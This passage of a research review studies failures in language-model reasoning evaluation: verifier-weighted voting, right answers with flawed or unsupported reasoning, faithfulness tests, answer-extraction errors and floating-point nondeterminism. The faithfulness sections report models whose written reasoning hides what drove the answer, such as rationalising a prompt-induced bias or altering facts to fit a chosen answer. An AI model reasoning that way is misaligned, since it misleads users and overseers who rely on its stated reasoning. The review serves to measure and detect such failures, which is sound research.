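On MATH-500, three of the four verifiers did worse than a plain vote, including both versions of the model that leads on ProcessBench. Their scores were still informative, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86. Asking Qwen3-235B to score its own answers also did worse than the vote, at 93.2%. The main exception is AIME 2024, where two verifiers did clearly better than the vote, but it has only 30 problems.

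The GPQA results should be read with caution. A plain vote was right on 33.3% of questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing and below the 40% that GPT-4.1 nano reached in Ding's audit. Unreadable or truncated answers may have lowered the score. Liu also states that the method falls back to the plain vote when a verifier's AUROC is below 0.6. ThinkPRM's AUROC on GPQA was 0.57, yet its accuracy differs from the vote's, so the fallback does not appear to have been used.

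In smaller tests, too, verification worked better as a supplement to agreement than as a replacement. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) found that verification alone lowered AUROC on three of four sets of medical questions, by 0.018 to 0.064, because a wrong answer with consistent reasoning still scored well. Using the scores to weight votes from four differently prompted agents improved the ranking. *Score × Decoder* (2026) compared several ways to weight a vote and found that a model's check of its own answers was the most reliable. Althoubi's fitted combination of six signals, including agreement, entropy, token probability and length, barely beat agreement alone. None of the six was a verifier's judgment of the steps, so his result doesn't rule out a gain from adding one.

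The gains from weighted voting also don't show whether a verifier can detect unanimous errors. If all 25 samples answer 62, a weighted vote returns 62 however low the verifier scores them, so every improvement in these experiments comes from questions on which the samples disagree. Choosing among 12 candidates likewise cannot help when none of them is right. The silent-failure flag is meant to catch the errors that these methods cannot correct.

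None of these experiments tests the four-quadrant rule. Sedoc and colleagues' check of unanimous answers comes closest, but they did not label the reasoning. The experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues and by Liu involve vote shares, verifier scores and gold answers for the same questions. Sorting those outputs into the four cells would show how often answers with high consensus and a low verifier score are wrong. Experts would still have to read the traces to find correct answers that the reasoning does not support.

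## Studies of right answers with invalid or unsupporting reasoning

A silent-failure detector can correctly flag flawed reasoning even when the answer is right. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 traces with right answers contained an error. Annotators of mathematics traces found flaws behind a larger share of right answers, but many of those flaws were gaps in the argument rather than false statements, and a strict verifier flags both.

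### Missing steps, harmless slips and failed arguments

Oladri and colleagues give the example of a model asked for 15% of 240. Its trace restates the question and then gives the answer, 36. Nothing in the trace is false, but the calculation is missing.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* shows two traces for a geometry problem. Each round of the problem reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model must find where it started. Two rounds return any point to its starting place, so six rounds do too, and the answer is (−7, −1).

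One model derived this correctly, but when it checked the result by running the process forward, it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). This slip doesn't affect the derivation. Another model treated each of the three movements as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It reached the right answer only because this process repeats every two rounds, and the same method would usually fail on a process that doesn't.

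The paper counts both traces as flawed. Someone who wants only the answer could accept either, but someone who wants to reuse the method should reject the one that miscounted the rounds. The four-quadrant rule doesn't make this distinction, so it could flag both traces as silent failures.

A solution can also leave out all the work that would support its answer. In an example from *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B lists seven steps for solving a competition problem, carries out none of them, and gives the right answer, 245.

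### How often annotators find flaws

The study of miracle steps has the most detailed counts. Four doctoral students read solutions to 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks, with four solutions per problem from each of two versions of Qwen3-4B. The researchers had trained one version with rewards for right answers alone, and the other with scores against a marking guide for each problem. The students found flawed reasoning behind 304 of 859 right answers, or 35%.

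| Benchmark | Right answers | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 44 (14%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) |

The paper sorts 131 cases from the version rewarded only for right answers into six types. The last column below, which is not from the paper, groups these types by the distinctions in the previous section.

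| Type | Example | Cases | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 | Missing step |
| Numerical coincidence | Canceling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 | Failed argument |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 | Missing step |
| Miracle step | The right value appears after steps that don't lead to it | 21 | Failed argument |
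| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 | Missing step |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 | Harmless slip |

Under this grouping, 73 cases are gaps, 43 are failed arguments and 15 are slips. The boundaries are rough, since generalizing from three cases could count as a failed argument, and the paper's category for irrelevant errors includes pairs of errors that cancel. The clips trace, for example, gives half of 48 as 22 and still reaches 72. Even so, if a detector flagged all 131 traces, only about a third of them would contain a failed argument.

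The researchers suspected that miracle steps come from memorized answers. They told the model to give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws. This fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation, and there were few miracle steps to analyze. If they are right, memorized answers may also tend to repeat across samples and so trigger silent-failure flags.

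Training with the marking guides cut miracle steps by 71%, as measured by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the guides. Human annotators found a smaller overall improvement, with flawed reasoning behind 38% of right answers from the version rewarded only for answers and 33% from the version trained with the guides.

Gemini's own labels included many false alarms. The paper's reported precision of 98.1% is for the solutions that Gemini passed as sound. Of the 388 solutions it flagged, annotators agreed that 295 (76%) were flawed. But it caught 97% of the flawed solutions, far more than the verifiers in the physics study. Gemini had the reference answer and a detailed description of each type of flaw, and the solutions came from a much weaker model. The annotators worked from a list of flaws that Gemini had drafted, which may have increased their agreement with it.

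Smaller verifiers did worse. A process reward model had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.38 for detecting flawed solutions, and Qwen3-4B with a prompt listing the flaws scored 0.55. A model trained to apply the marking guides scored 0.69, but it needs a guide for every problem. Flagging every solution would score 0.52 if 35% were flawed, as in the human-labeled set.

The study also tested four leading 2025 models on 32 problems that the small model had sometimes answered correctly, but never with sound reasoning. Annotators found flaws behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems because the researchers chose problems where flawed solutions were likely. Many of the flaws were gaps, such as GPT-5 dividing by an expression without considering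 whether it could be zero. Annotators sometimes struggled to judge o4-mini's traces because they were so brief.

### More samples, same flaws

Drawing more samples does not remove flawed solutions. Wang and colleagues drew up to 256 solutions per problem from Llama and Qwen models and used a reward model to choose one, either directly or after a weighted vote on the answer. People then read the chosen solutions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, but a gap remained between the share of right answers and the share with sound reasoning.

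The paper shows the size of this gap only in charts. Flaws were more common on harder benchmarks. They were also more common in Llama-3.1-70B than in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a much smaller model specialized in mathematics, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

The rates also depend on how strict the annotators were. They could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, but one of the paper's examples of a flawed solution seems to contain such an error. The model calculates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.32, when it is about 3.85, but the required answer is only the integer part, which is 3 either way.

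The gap is larger when any one of many attempts can count as a success. Given 1,024 attempts per AIME 2024 problem, the Qwen3-4B version that was rewarded only for correct answers found the right answer at least once for about 58% of problems, but with reasoning that Gemini accepted for only 27%. A lucky answer that appears once in 1,024 attempts would rarely win a vote, so these figures probably overstate the problem for high-consensus answers. Neither study reports how often reasoning is flawed at different levels of consensus, which someone using the four-quadrant rule would need to know.

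### Hollow convergence in compressed models

Oladri and colleagues use the term "hollow convergence" for right answers with missing or unverifiable reasoning, mostly cases with gaps in the reasoning. They tested whether hollow convergence changes under quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Five models answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks at three levels of precision. Llama-3.3-70B, which had access to the gold labels, then classified the 30,000 outputs.

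| Model | 32 bits | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 13.8% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.8% | 25.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 30.8% | 30.1% | 30.2% |

The paper does not specify whether these are shares of all outputs or only of right answers. Its power calculation uses all 2,000 outputs per setting, which suggests they are shares of all outputs. If so, more than half of the smallest model's right answers at 32 bits were hollow, because it answered only about 60% of questions correctly.

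Under quantization, the rate fell or stayed about level in every model, although the paper's conclusion describes an increase. The claim that smaller models are more affected is also doubtful, since the rate fell by more than half for Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed for the smaller Mistral 7B. The paper reports no significant change for Qwen2.5 7B, but its rate fell by a third, which should be clearly significant with 2,000 outputs per setting.

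Differences between benchmarks are easier to interpret. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, 0.4% to 2.6% of outputs were hollow. The highest rates were on LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests of logic and science. A model usually has to write out a calculation to get it right, but it can choose an option from memory. There may be little to derive on a question that tests recall, so a verifier that requires a derivation would flag many answers that contain no mistake.

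The labels are uncertain. The two human annotators' agreement on hollow convergence had a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two answers that the paper gives as examples of wrong answers are actually correct, including that a car traveling at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours covers 150 miles. Hollow traces are also hard to recognize from their wording, since the best text classifier reached an F1 of only 0.53.

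### Traces that point to another answer

A trace can also be free of errors and still not support its answer. Suppose a model is asked whether film A came out before film B. Its trace reads "A came out in 1994. B came out in 1999," and it answers yes.

An entailment check hides the model's answer and determines which answer the trace implies. Here the dates in the trace imply "yes", so the model's "yes" passes, and a "no" would have failed. The check doesn't test whether the dates are true.

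A counterfactual check might replace 1994 with 2004 in the trace and let the model continue from the edited version. The answer should then change to no. If it is still yes, the trace may not have determined the answer, or the model may have learned the real date in training and ignored the edit.

*Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the entailment check to more than 65,000 traces. Six models answered multiple-choice questions, mainly on history and politics, in six languages. The researchers removed the final answers and translated the traces into English. Llama 4 Scout then judged which option each trace supported, or marked the trace inconclusive. The table gives the range across the six models.

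| Language | Mismatch when the answer was right | Mismatch when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Hindi | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Arabic | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Ukrainian | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Korean | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

Mismatched traces were much more common among wrong answers than right ones, but because most answers were right, 57% of Llama 3.3 70B's mismatched traces in English and 60% in Korean had right answers. The check also missed most errors, since only 11% of the model's wrong answers in English and 22% in Korean had a mismatched trace.

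The paper concludes that mismatch is at least twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts. For right answers, nearly all of this difference comes from Korean. Translation may be partly responsible. The reported check of translation quality covered only 30 Spanish traces, so it doesn't rule this out.

The judge is another source of error. It chose the same option as human annotators in 15 of 24 test cases (62.5%). In one published example, the trace rejects option A and argues for option D, but the judge recorded A. The judge's input also included the question, so it could have answered the question itself instead of identifying the option the trace supported. That would hide some mismatches when the final answer was right and create false ones when it was wrong, which could explain part of the difference between the two columns.

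In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar mismatches in models that reason about images. In one example, a model is asked to count the rhombuses in a folding door. It works out 10, adds 1 to get 11, then states without explanation that the answer should be 20, which is right. A judge without access to the gold label compared the conclusion of each trace with the submitted answer. Across five benchmarks, the share of right answers that failed this check ranged from 2% for Perception-R1 to 10% for Vision-G1. The low figure for Perception-R1 suggests that the judge rarely raises false alarms on right answers.

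Training affects how often these mismatches occur. The judge flagged them in 8% of right answers from the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in 12% after training that rewarded only the final answer. The share was 4% when the reward also covered key reasoning steps. This reward also gave slightly higher accuracy than the answer-only reward.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes "answer flipping", in which a model gives the same reasoning for a question and its reversed version but doesn't reverse its answer. For example, if films A and B came out in 1994 and 1999, the model would cite those years both times and answer yes both when asked if A came out first and when asked if B did. One of the two answers must contradict its reasoning, so an entailment check could catch it.

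The study asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. The share of pairs with any systematic inconsistency ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Answer flipping was one of the less common patterns; more often, a model changed the facts or the argument to suit its answer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, arguing that the comparison is meaningless across continents. Each trace supports its own answer, so an entailment check would pass both. Asking the reversed question exposes the contradiction without a gold label, but doesn't show which answer is wrong.

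### What counterfactual tests measure

Experiments that change a model's input or trace became common in 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt, in one test by reordering the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their traces justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Biasing prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

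Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead changed the trace by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler text. Answers depended on the trace much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended on it less.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests compare one output with another. The tests therefore measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not whether its explanation describes its internal computation. In the film example, a model might settle on yes before writing any dates, then answer no when given an edited trace with a later date. It would pass the counterfactual test even though the dates did not affect its original answer.

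Supporters of these tests can accept this and still find them useful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* calls its measure "behavioural faithfulness" and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation, so a failed test can be informative even though passing proves little. Readers deciding whether to rely on a written argument also need to know whether it leads to its answer, which an entailment check can test without any claim about the computation.

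The objection is more damaging to counterfactual sensitivity as Shukla and colleagues use it, because a model that justifies an answer it has already chosen could still pass the test. A failure is also ambiguous, because a capable model may notice an inserted mistake and correct it. Evidence about the model's computation has to come from inside the model. The study of reversed questions used probes to show that a model's activations partly encoded its bias toward yes or no before it began to reason.

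### Does voting make reasoning more faithful?

In a January 2026 study, Mehta examined whether majority voting improves faithfulness as well as accuracy. With five samples, Claude Opus 4.5's faithfulness score rose sharply, but its accuracy fell. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while its faithfulness score barely changed.

These scores are a poor measure of reasoning quality because they record only whether reasoning changed the answer. A strong model would probably answer 72 to the clips problem with or without reasoning, so a valid trace would count as unfaithful even if the model used it. A trace with the faulty sum 48 + 24 = 62 would count as faithful because it changed the answer from 72 to 62. So the score can rise when a model makes more mistakes or when the parser misreads more answers. Either could contribute to a result like Claude's, in which faithfulness rises as accuracy falls.

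Voting also doesn't change the traces, so it can improve the reasoning a user sees only if the winning answer comes with better traces or the system picks a better one from among them. The false-positive study by Wang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. After some of its weighted votes, people read the highest-scoring trace for the winning answer and still found flawed reasoning behind right answers.

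## Experiments on extraction and decoding as causes of low agreement

When the primary trace is sound but the sampled answers disagree, the extraction flag points to a fault in answer extraction or decoding. Researchers have measured both faults, mostly by their effect on accuracy rather than agreement.

### How a parser turns one answer into several

Suppose a train leaves at 2:50 and arrives at 3:35, and the question asks how many hours the journey takes. The right answer is 0.75. Every trace in the table reaches that result or is progressing toward it, but a simple parser would not record 0.75 for any of them.

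| Cause | End of the trace | What the parser records |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The journey takes 45 minutes. | 45 |
| Fractions | The journey takes 3/4 of an hour. | 3/4 |
| Option text | The answer is 0.75. (The question has lettered options.) | Nothing, because it expects a letter |
| Earlier candidate | The answer is 0.85. But an hour has 60 minutes, so it is really 0.75. | 0.85 |
| Truncated output | From 2:50 to 3:00 is 10 | 10 |

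Several of these faults can affect one output. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies five extraction rules to one Qwen3-32B response to a multiple-choice question, with differing results. One rule finds no answer, another takes one from the middle of the reasoning, a third returns the text of an option instead of its letter, and a fourth finds the right letter. The fifth returns the last standalone capital letter, C, which is a unit of measurement in the option's text.

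Even a low parser error rate can hide unanimous agreement when there are many samples. If all 16 samples for a question give the same answer and the parser misreads 5% of outputs, the chance that it reads all 16 correctly is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. The other 56% of such questions would appear to have at least one dissenting sample.

### How much the extraction rule matters

Jo and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models' ranking depended on the rule used to extract their answers. Among the three Qwen3 models, a strict rule put the 8-billion-parameter model first, while a broader rule put the 14-billion-parameter model first. The differences in accuracy were larger on the word problems in GSM8K.

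| Extraction method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrases such as "The answer is" | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Flexible rule from a standard toolkit | 33.3% | 19.3% | 69.2% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5% | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| Wider set of answer phrases | 89.6% | 91.9% | 63.1% |
| Answer regeneration | 95.0% | 91.1% | 76.0% |

The flexible rule was the best of the four for R1-Llama-8B but missed most of Qwen3-8B's correct answers. A parser tuned on one model may therefore create disagreement when a team switches to another model.

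Answer regeneration replaces the extraction rule with a second call to the model. The model receives the question and its trace, followed by the word "Answer:", and replies with its reasoning mode off. On MMLU, this scored 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points higher than the best rule for each model. The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B, from 82.1% to 87.1%. Jo and colleagues labeled by hand 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed, and regeneration matched those labels far more often.

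A model asked to regenerate an answer could solve the question afresh instead of reading the trace, which would raise accuracy while hiding what the trace concluded. Most of the gain seems to come from reading the trace, because Gemma 3 1B scored 86.9% when it regenerated answers from Qwen3-32B's traces, and a model that small could not get close to this score alone. But the second call may sometimes contribute its own answer. Answers regenerated from R1-Llama-8B's traces were 68.8% accurate when the same model regenerated them and 72.5% accurate when Qwen3-8B did. The stronger model may have read the traces better or corrected some of them.

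This matters most for unfinished traces, which made up 2.8% to 6.8% of outputs under a limit of 4,096 tokens. Regeneration returns an answer even when the trace contains none. This adds a vote to the consensus score that no completed derivation supports, though it may be a reasonable way to give credit for partial work in a benchmark score.

### Unread answers and unmatched answers

An accuracy score can fall because a parser finds no answer or because it fails to match the answer it finds to the key. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) separated these errors for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. Another language model, given the reference answers, judged which outputs were correct, and human annotators agreed with 97.5% of its labels.

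Parse failure rates depended strongly on the task. On open-form mathematics, the parser failed on more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. On multiple-choice questions, failure rates for medium and large models were often near zero. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of error reduced accuracy.

| Model | Task | Answer not found | Answer not matched |
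|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Open-form mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Open-form mathematics | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Answers from a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 |

Llama-3 70B lost 29 points, so nearly half of its unread outputs probably contained a right answer. Qwen-3 32B lost only 2.6 points with about 20% of its outputs unread, which suggests that most of those outputs contained no right answer. Some may have reached the study's limit of 2,048 tokens before the model stated an answer.

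Gemma's answers mostly followed the requested format, and the parser found nearly all of them, but many were too wordy to match the key. If samples express the same answer in different words, a consensus score based on matching text would count each wording as a separate answer.

With better extraction rules, a parser can find an answer in almost every output. In *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026) used a parser that first looked for a marker requested in the prompt, then tried LaTeX boxes, numbers, symbolic expressions and concluding phrases. They also converted units, fractions, decimals and percentages to a standard form. Across three small models and three sets of mathematics questions, the parser failed to find an answer in at most 0.16% of outputs.

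That figure doesn't include answers the parser misread. A rule that falls back on any number in the output will nearly always find one, and if it's the wrong number, the study counts the model as wrong. Phi3:3.8b got only 2.5% of the grade 8 questions right, although the parser found an answer in all but 0.16% of its outputs. Powers and colleagues warn that the shared prompt may not have matched the format this model expects. That mismatch would arise before the model writes anything, so extracting the answer again would not fix it.

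A language model can also decide whether two answers are equivalent, but this can introduce larger errors than it removes. Jo and colleagues had several models compare TriviaQA answers with the answer key. The measured accuracy of the same Qwen3-32B outputs was 3.1% when Qwen3-32B judged them and 93.9% when R1-Llama-8B did. Manual checks showed that Qwen3-32B tended to reject equivalent answers, while R1-Llama-8B tended to accept different ones. If these judges grouped 16 samples by meaning, Qwen3-32B could separate equivalent answers and understate agreement, while R1-Llama-8B could group different answers together and overstate it.

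### Outputs that stop too early

A truncated output is especially misleading when a parser falls back on the last number in the output. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 15 competition problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On one problem, two models ran out of tokens one step before the answer. The parser took an intermediate value from the unfinished work, and the system recorded a confidence of 1.0.

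Inference software usually reports whether a model stopped by itself or reached the limit, so this fault is easy to detect. Eleven of the 12 runs that ended naturally were right, compared with 11 of all 45 runs. The study is too small to assume that these rates apply elsewhere, and its figures don't fully agree. They leave only one error among the completed runs, but the study also describes a problem on which all three models finished with the same wrong answer, which would mean at least three.

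A model can still give a wrong answer when it has enough tokens to finish. On another problem, whose answer is 797, QwQ-32B appeared to answer 16,777,192 when cut off at 4,096 tokens. With 8,192 tokens, it finished, showed in its trace that its candidate answer of 34 was wrong, and submitted 34 anyway.

### Deliberate sampling and numerical variation

RAFS's 16 samples are meant to differ, so their variation is not in itself a decoding fault. Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but the output can change with the hardware or the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together.

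The cause is rounding. Most systems run language models with 16-bit numbers, which can represent only certain values, with gaps between them. In the BF16 format, the next value after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then changes nothing. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the batch size and the number of processors.

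These tiny differences can determine which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. In one run that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the two runs produce different words, each continues from different text, so the rest of the traces can diverge.

Let $z_1$ be the model's score for the leading token before it converts scores to probabilities, and $z_2$ the score of a competitor. If a change in arithmetic adds $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to these scores, the competitor overtakes the leader when

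$$\delta_2-\delta_1 > z_1-z_2.$$

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this condition by running the same models in BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format. TinyLlama-1.1B's output differed between the two formats on 59 of 100 GSM8K questions. At the steps where outputs diverged, the median gap between the top two token scores was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matched steps in outputs that stayed the same. Running both versions with 32-bit arithmetic removed every difference.

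Batch size has a similar effect. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the outputs of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model when it processed one sequence at a time and when it processed 32 together. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the run with one sequence at a time changed nothing, so the differences came from batch size, not random variation.

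Rare changes add up over a long answer. In a separate test on GSM8K with BF16, 197 tokens changed across 256 answers that averaged 119 tokens, a rate of about 0.65% per token. If the changes fell at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.0065)^{119} \approx 54\%,$$

which is almost exactly the 53.8% that the researchers observed. At the same rate, a trace of 1,000 tokens would almost always change somewhere.

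### Changed text and changed answers

A different token may produce only a different phrase, so the share of changed texts can greatly overstate the effect on answers.

| Study and model | Setting changed | Outputs with different text | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, TinyLlama on GSM8K | Number format | 59% | 42% had different final answers |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B on HumanEval | Number format | 74% | 2.4% had different test outcomes |
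| Yuan and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 | GPU type, GPU count and batch size | Over 90% | Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 point |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K | Batch size | 54% | Not measured |

Two programs with different text can pass the same tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. In mathematics, however, flipped tokens are not always harmless. Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times as common among them as expected. TinyLlama's 42% is probably a poor guide to stronger models, because TinyLlama solves very few GSM8K problems and has no stable answer to many of them.

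Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many individual answers change. On 100 GSM8K questions, Qwen2.5-3B got 27% right in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but 9 questions were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19 changed between right and wrong. For Llama-3.2-3B, which got 66% right, only 2% of questions changed. Two models are too few to show whether more accurate models are generally more stable.

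Yuan and colleagues ran each model under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy varied most on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three answers, but that is enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that rounding adds variation when models sample at a temperature of 0.7, but the evidence for this is weaker. With 64 samples per AIME problem, the same model's average accuracy varied slightly more across settings in 32-bit arithmetic than in BF16. Since 32-bit arithmetic had removed the variation under greedy decoding, ordinary sampling noise probably explains much of what remained when the model sampled.

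Low consensus among RAFS's 16 samples is therefore weak evidence of a numerical fault. Such a fault is more likely to affect the primary answer, which comes from a single greedy run. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic makes that answer reproducible but takes about twice the memory and time. It doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, because it only settles a near tie the same way each time.

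### Tests that separate the causes

Most of these causes leave different evidence, so a team can test for them in turn, starting with checks on outputs it already has.

1. Convert equivalent answers to one form, including units, fractions and option letters, and count the votes again.
2. Check why each output stopped. Set aside any that reached the token limit, or run them again with a higher limit.
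3. Extract the answer again from each stored trace without changing its text. If the answer changes, compare both readings with the trace.
4. Repeat greedy decoding several times with the same hardware, number format and batch size. Then change one setting at a time.
5. Run the verifier on every sampled trace as well as the primary one.
6. Paraphrase the question and answer each version by greedy decoding.

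The truncation check comes before extraction because regeneration would produce an answer even for an unfinished trace. The last three tests need more computation, and the first three may resolve the disagreement without them.

Suppose the primary trace for the train problem is sound and gives 0.75 hours. Among 16 samples, the parser records 0.75 eight times, 45 four times and 0.85 four times. The four traces recorded as 45 all end in "45 minutes", so converting the units merges them with the largest group and changes the split from 8–4–4 to 12–4. The conversion has to use the unit written in the trace, because an answer of "45 hours" would be wrong and should stay separate.

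The share of the most common answer rises from 50% to 75%. RAFS's consensus score, computed only over observed answers, rises from 0.05 to 0.19. Shukla and colleagues would count this as a successful repair, but 0.19 is still low, and the system could raise the extraction flag again even though it has already corrected the units.

Reading the remaining four traces shows that they have three different causes.

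| Remaining traces | What they contain | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | Considers 0.85, rejects it and concludes 0.75 | The parser took an earlier candidate |
| One | Stops while checking 0.85 | The output was truncated |
| Two | Calculates 3.35 − 2.50 = 0.85 | The model treated clock times as decimals |

After these corrections, 13 samples answer 0.75, two answer 0.85 and one has no final answer. Agreement among the 15 finished samples is 87%. Eight samples originally seemed to disagree with the largest group, but only two have a reasoning error in their final answer. Those two should still count as 0.85, because extracting 0.75 from them would misreport the model's answer.

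### One valid trace does not clear the others

The verifier could easily miss the two faulty traces if it read only the primary one. Each sample is a separate derivation, so one valid sample doesn't show that the others are valid. A model that solves a problem in three samples out of four will average four wrong answers in 16, even if its greedy trace is sound and the parser works perfectly.

Verifying all 16 traces also raises the number of false alarms. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of sound traces and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one of 16 sound traces about 81% of the time. Knowing which traces it rejects is therefore more useful than knowing whether it rejects any. If it rejects both traces that end in 0.85 and one of the 13 that end in 0.75, faulty reasoning is a likely explanation for the split. If it accepts traces for both answers, either it missed an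 error or the question allows two readings.

If repeated greedy decoding gives a primary answer of 0.75 at one batch size and 0.85 at another, rounding has changed which method the model follows. The near tie between methods that made this possible may also explain the two faulty samples, since random sampling would sometimes choose the same wrong method. Fixing the batch size would stop the primary answer from changing but leave the model just as uncertain.

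### Paraphrasing the question

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested how often answers depend on wording. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks, and two automatic checks removed rewrites that changed the meaning. Thirteen models answered every version with deterministic decoding. Equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same answer, so differences in format should explain little of any disagreement between answers.

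A set of paraphrases counted as conflicting if the model's results did not all receive the same label, such as correct or incorrect. On GSM8K, this happened for 15% of questions with GPT-4.1 and 48% with Qwen3-0.6B. The answer to the original wording disagreed with the majority across paraphrases less often, on 3% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 18% for Qwen3-0.6B. A single paraphrase could therefore suggest a problem even when most paraphrases agree.

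Some of the conflict may come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the sampled pairs asked the same thing, depending on the dataset. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models, while majority accuracy usually changed less. A few faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern, but models that had memorized the original wording could produce it too. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter validation did not change their conclusions.

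Numerical variation could explain other changes, particularly in models that run on a company's servers, where the user cannot fix the batch size. To rule this out, a team can run the original wording as many times as it runs paraphrases. Wording is a likely cause only if answers change more across paraphrases than across these repeats.

Clarifying the question is a different test from paraphrasing it. The train problem doesn't say whether 2:50 and 3:35 are both in the afternoon. If two samples had answered 12.75 instead of 0.85, they could have assumed that the train left in the morning. A faithful paraphrase would keep this ambiguity, so the samples might still disagree. Adding "p.m." to both times should remove the ambiguity. If the samples then agree on 0.75, the original wording caused the disagreement.

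### When a parser fault produces agreement

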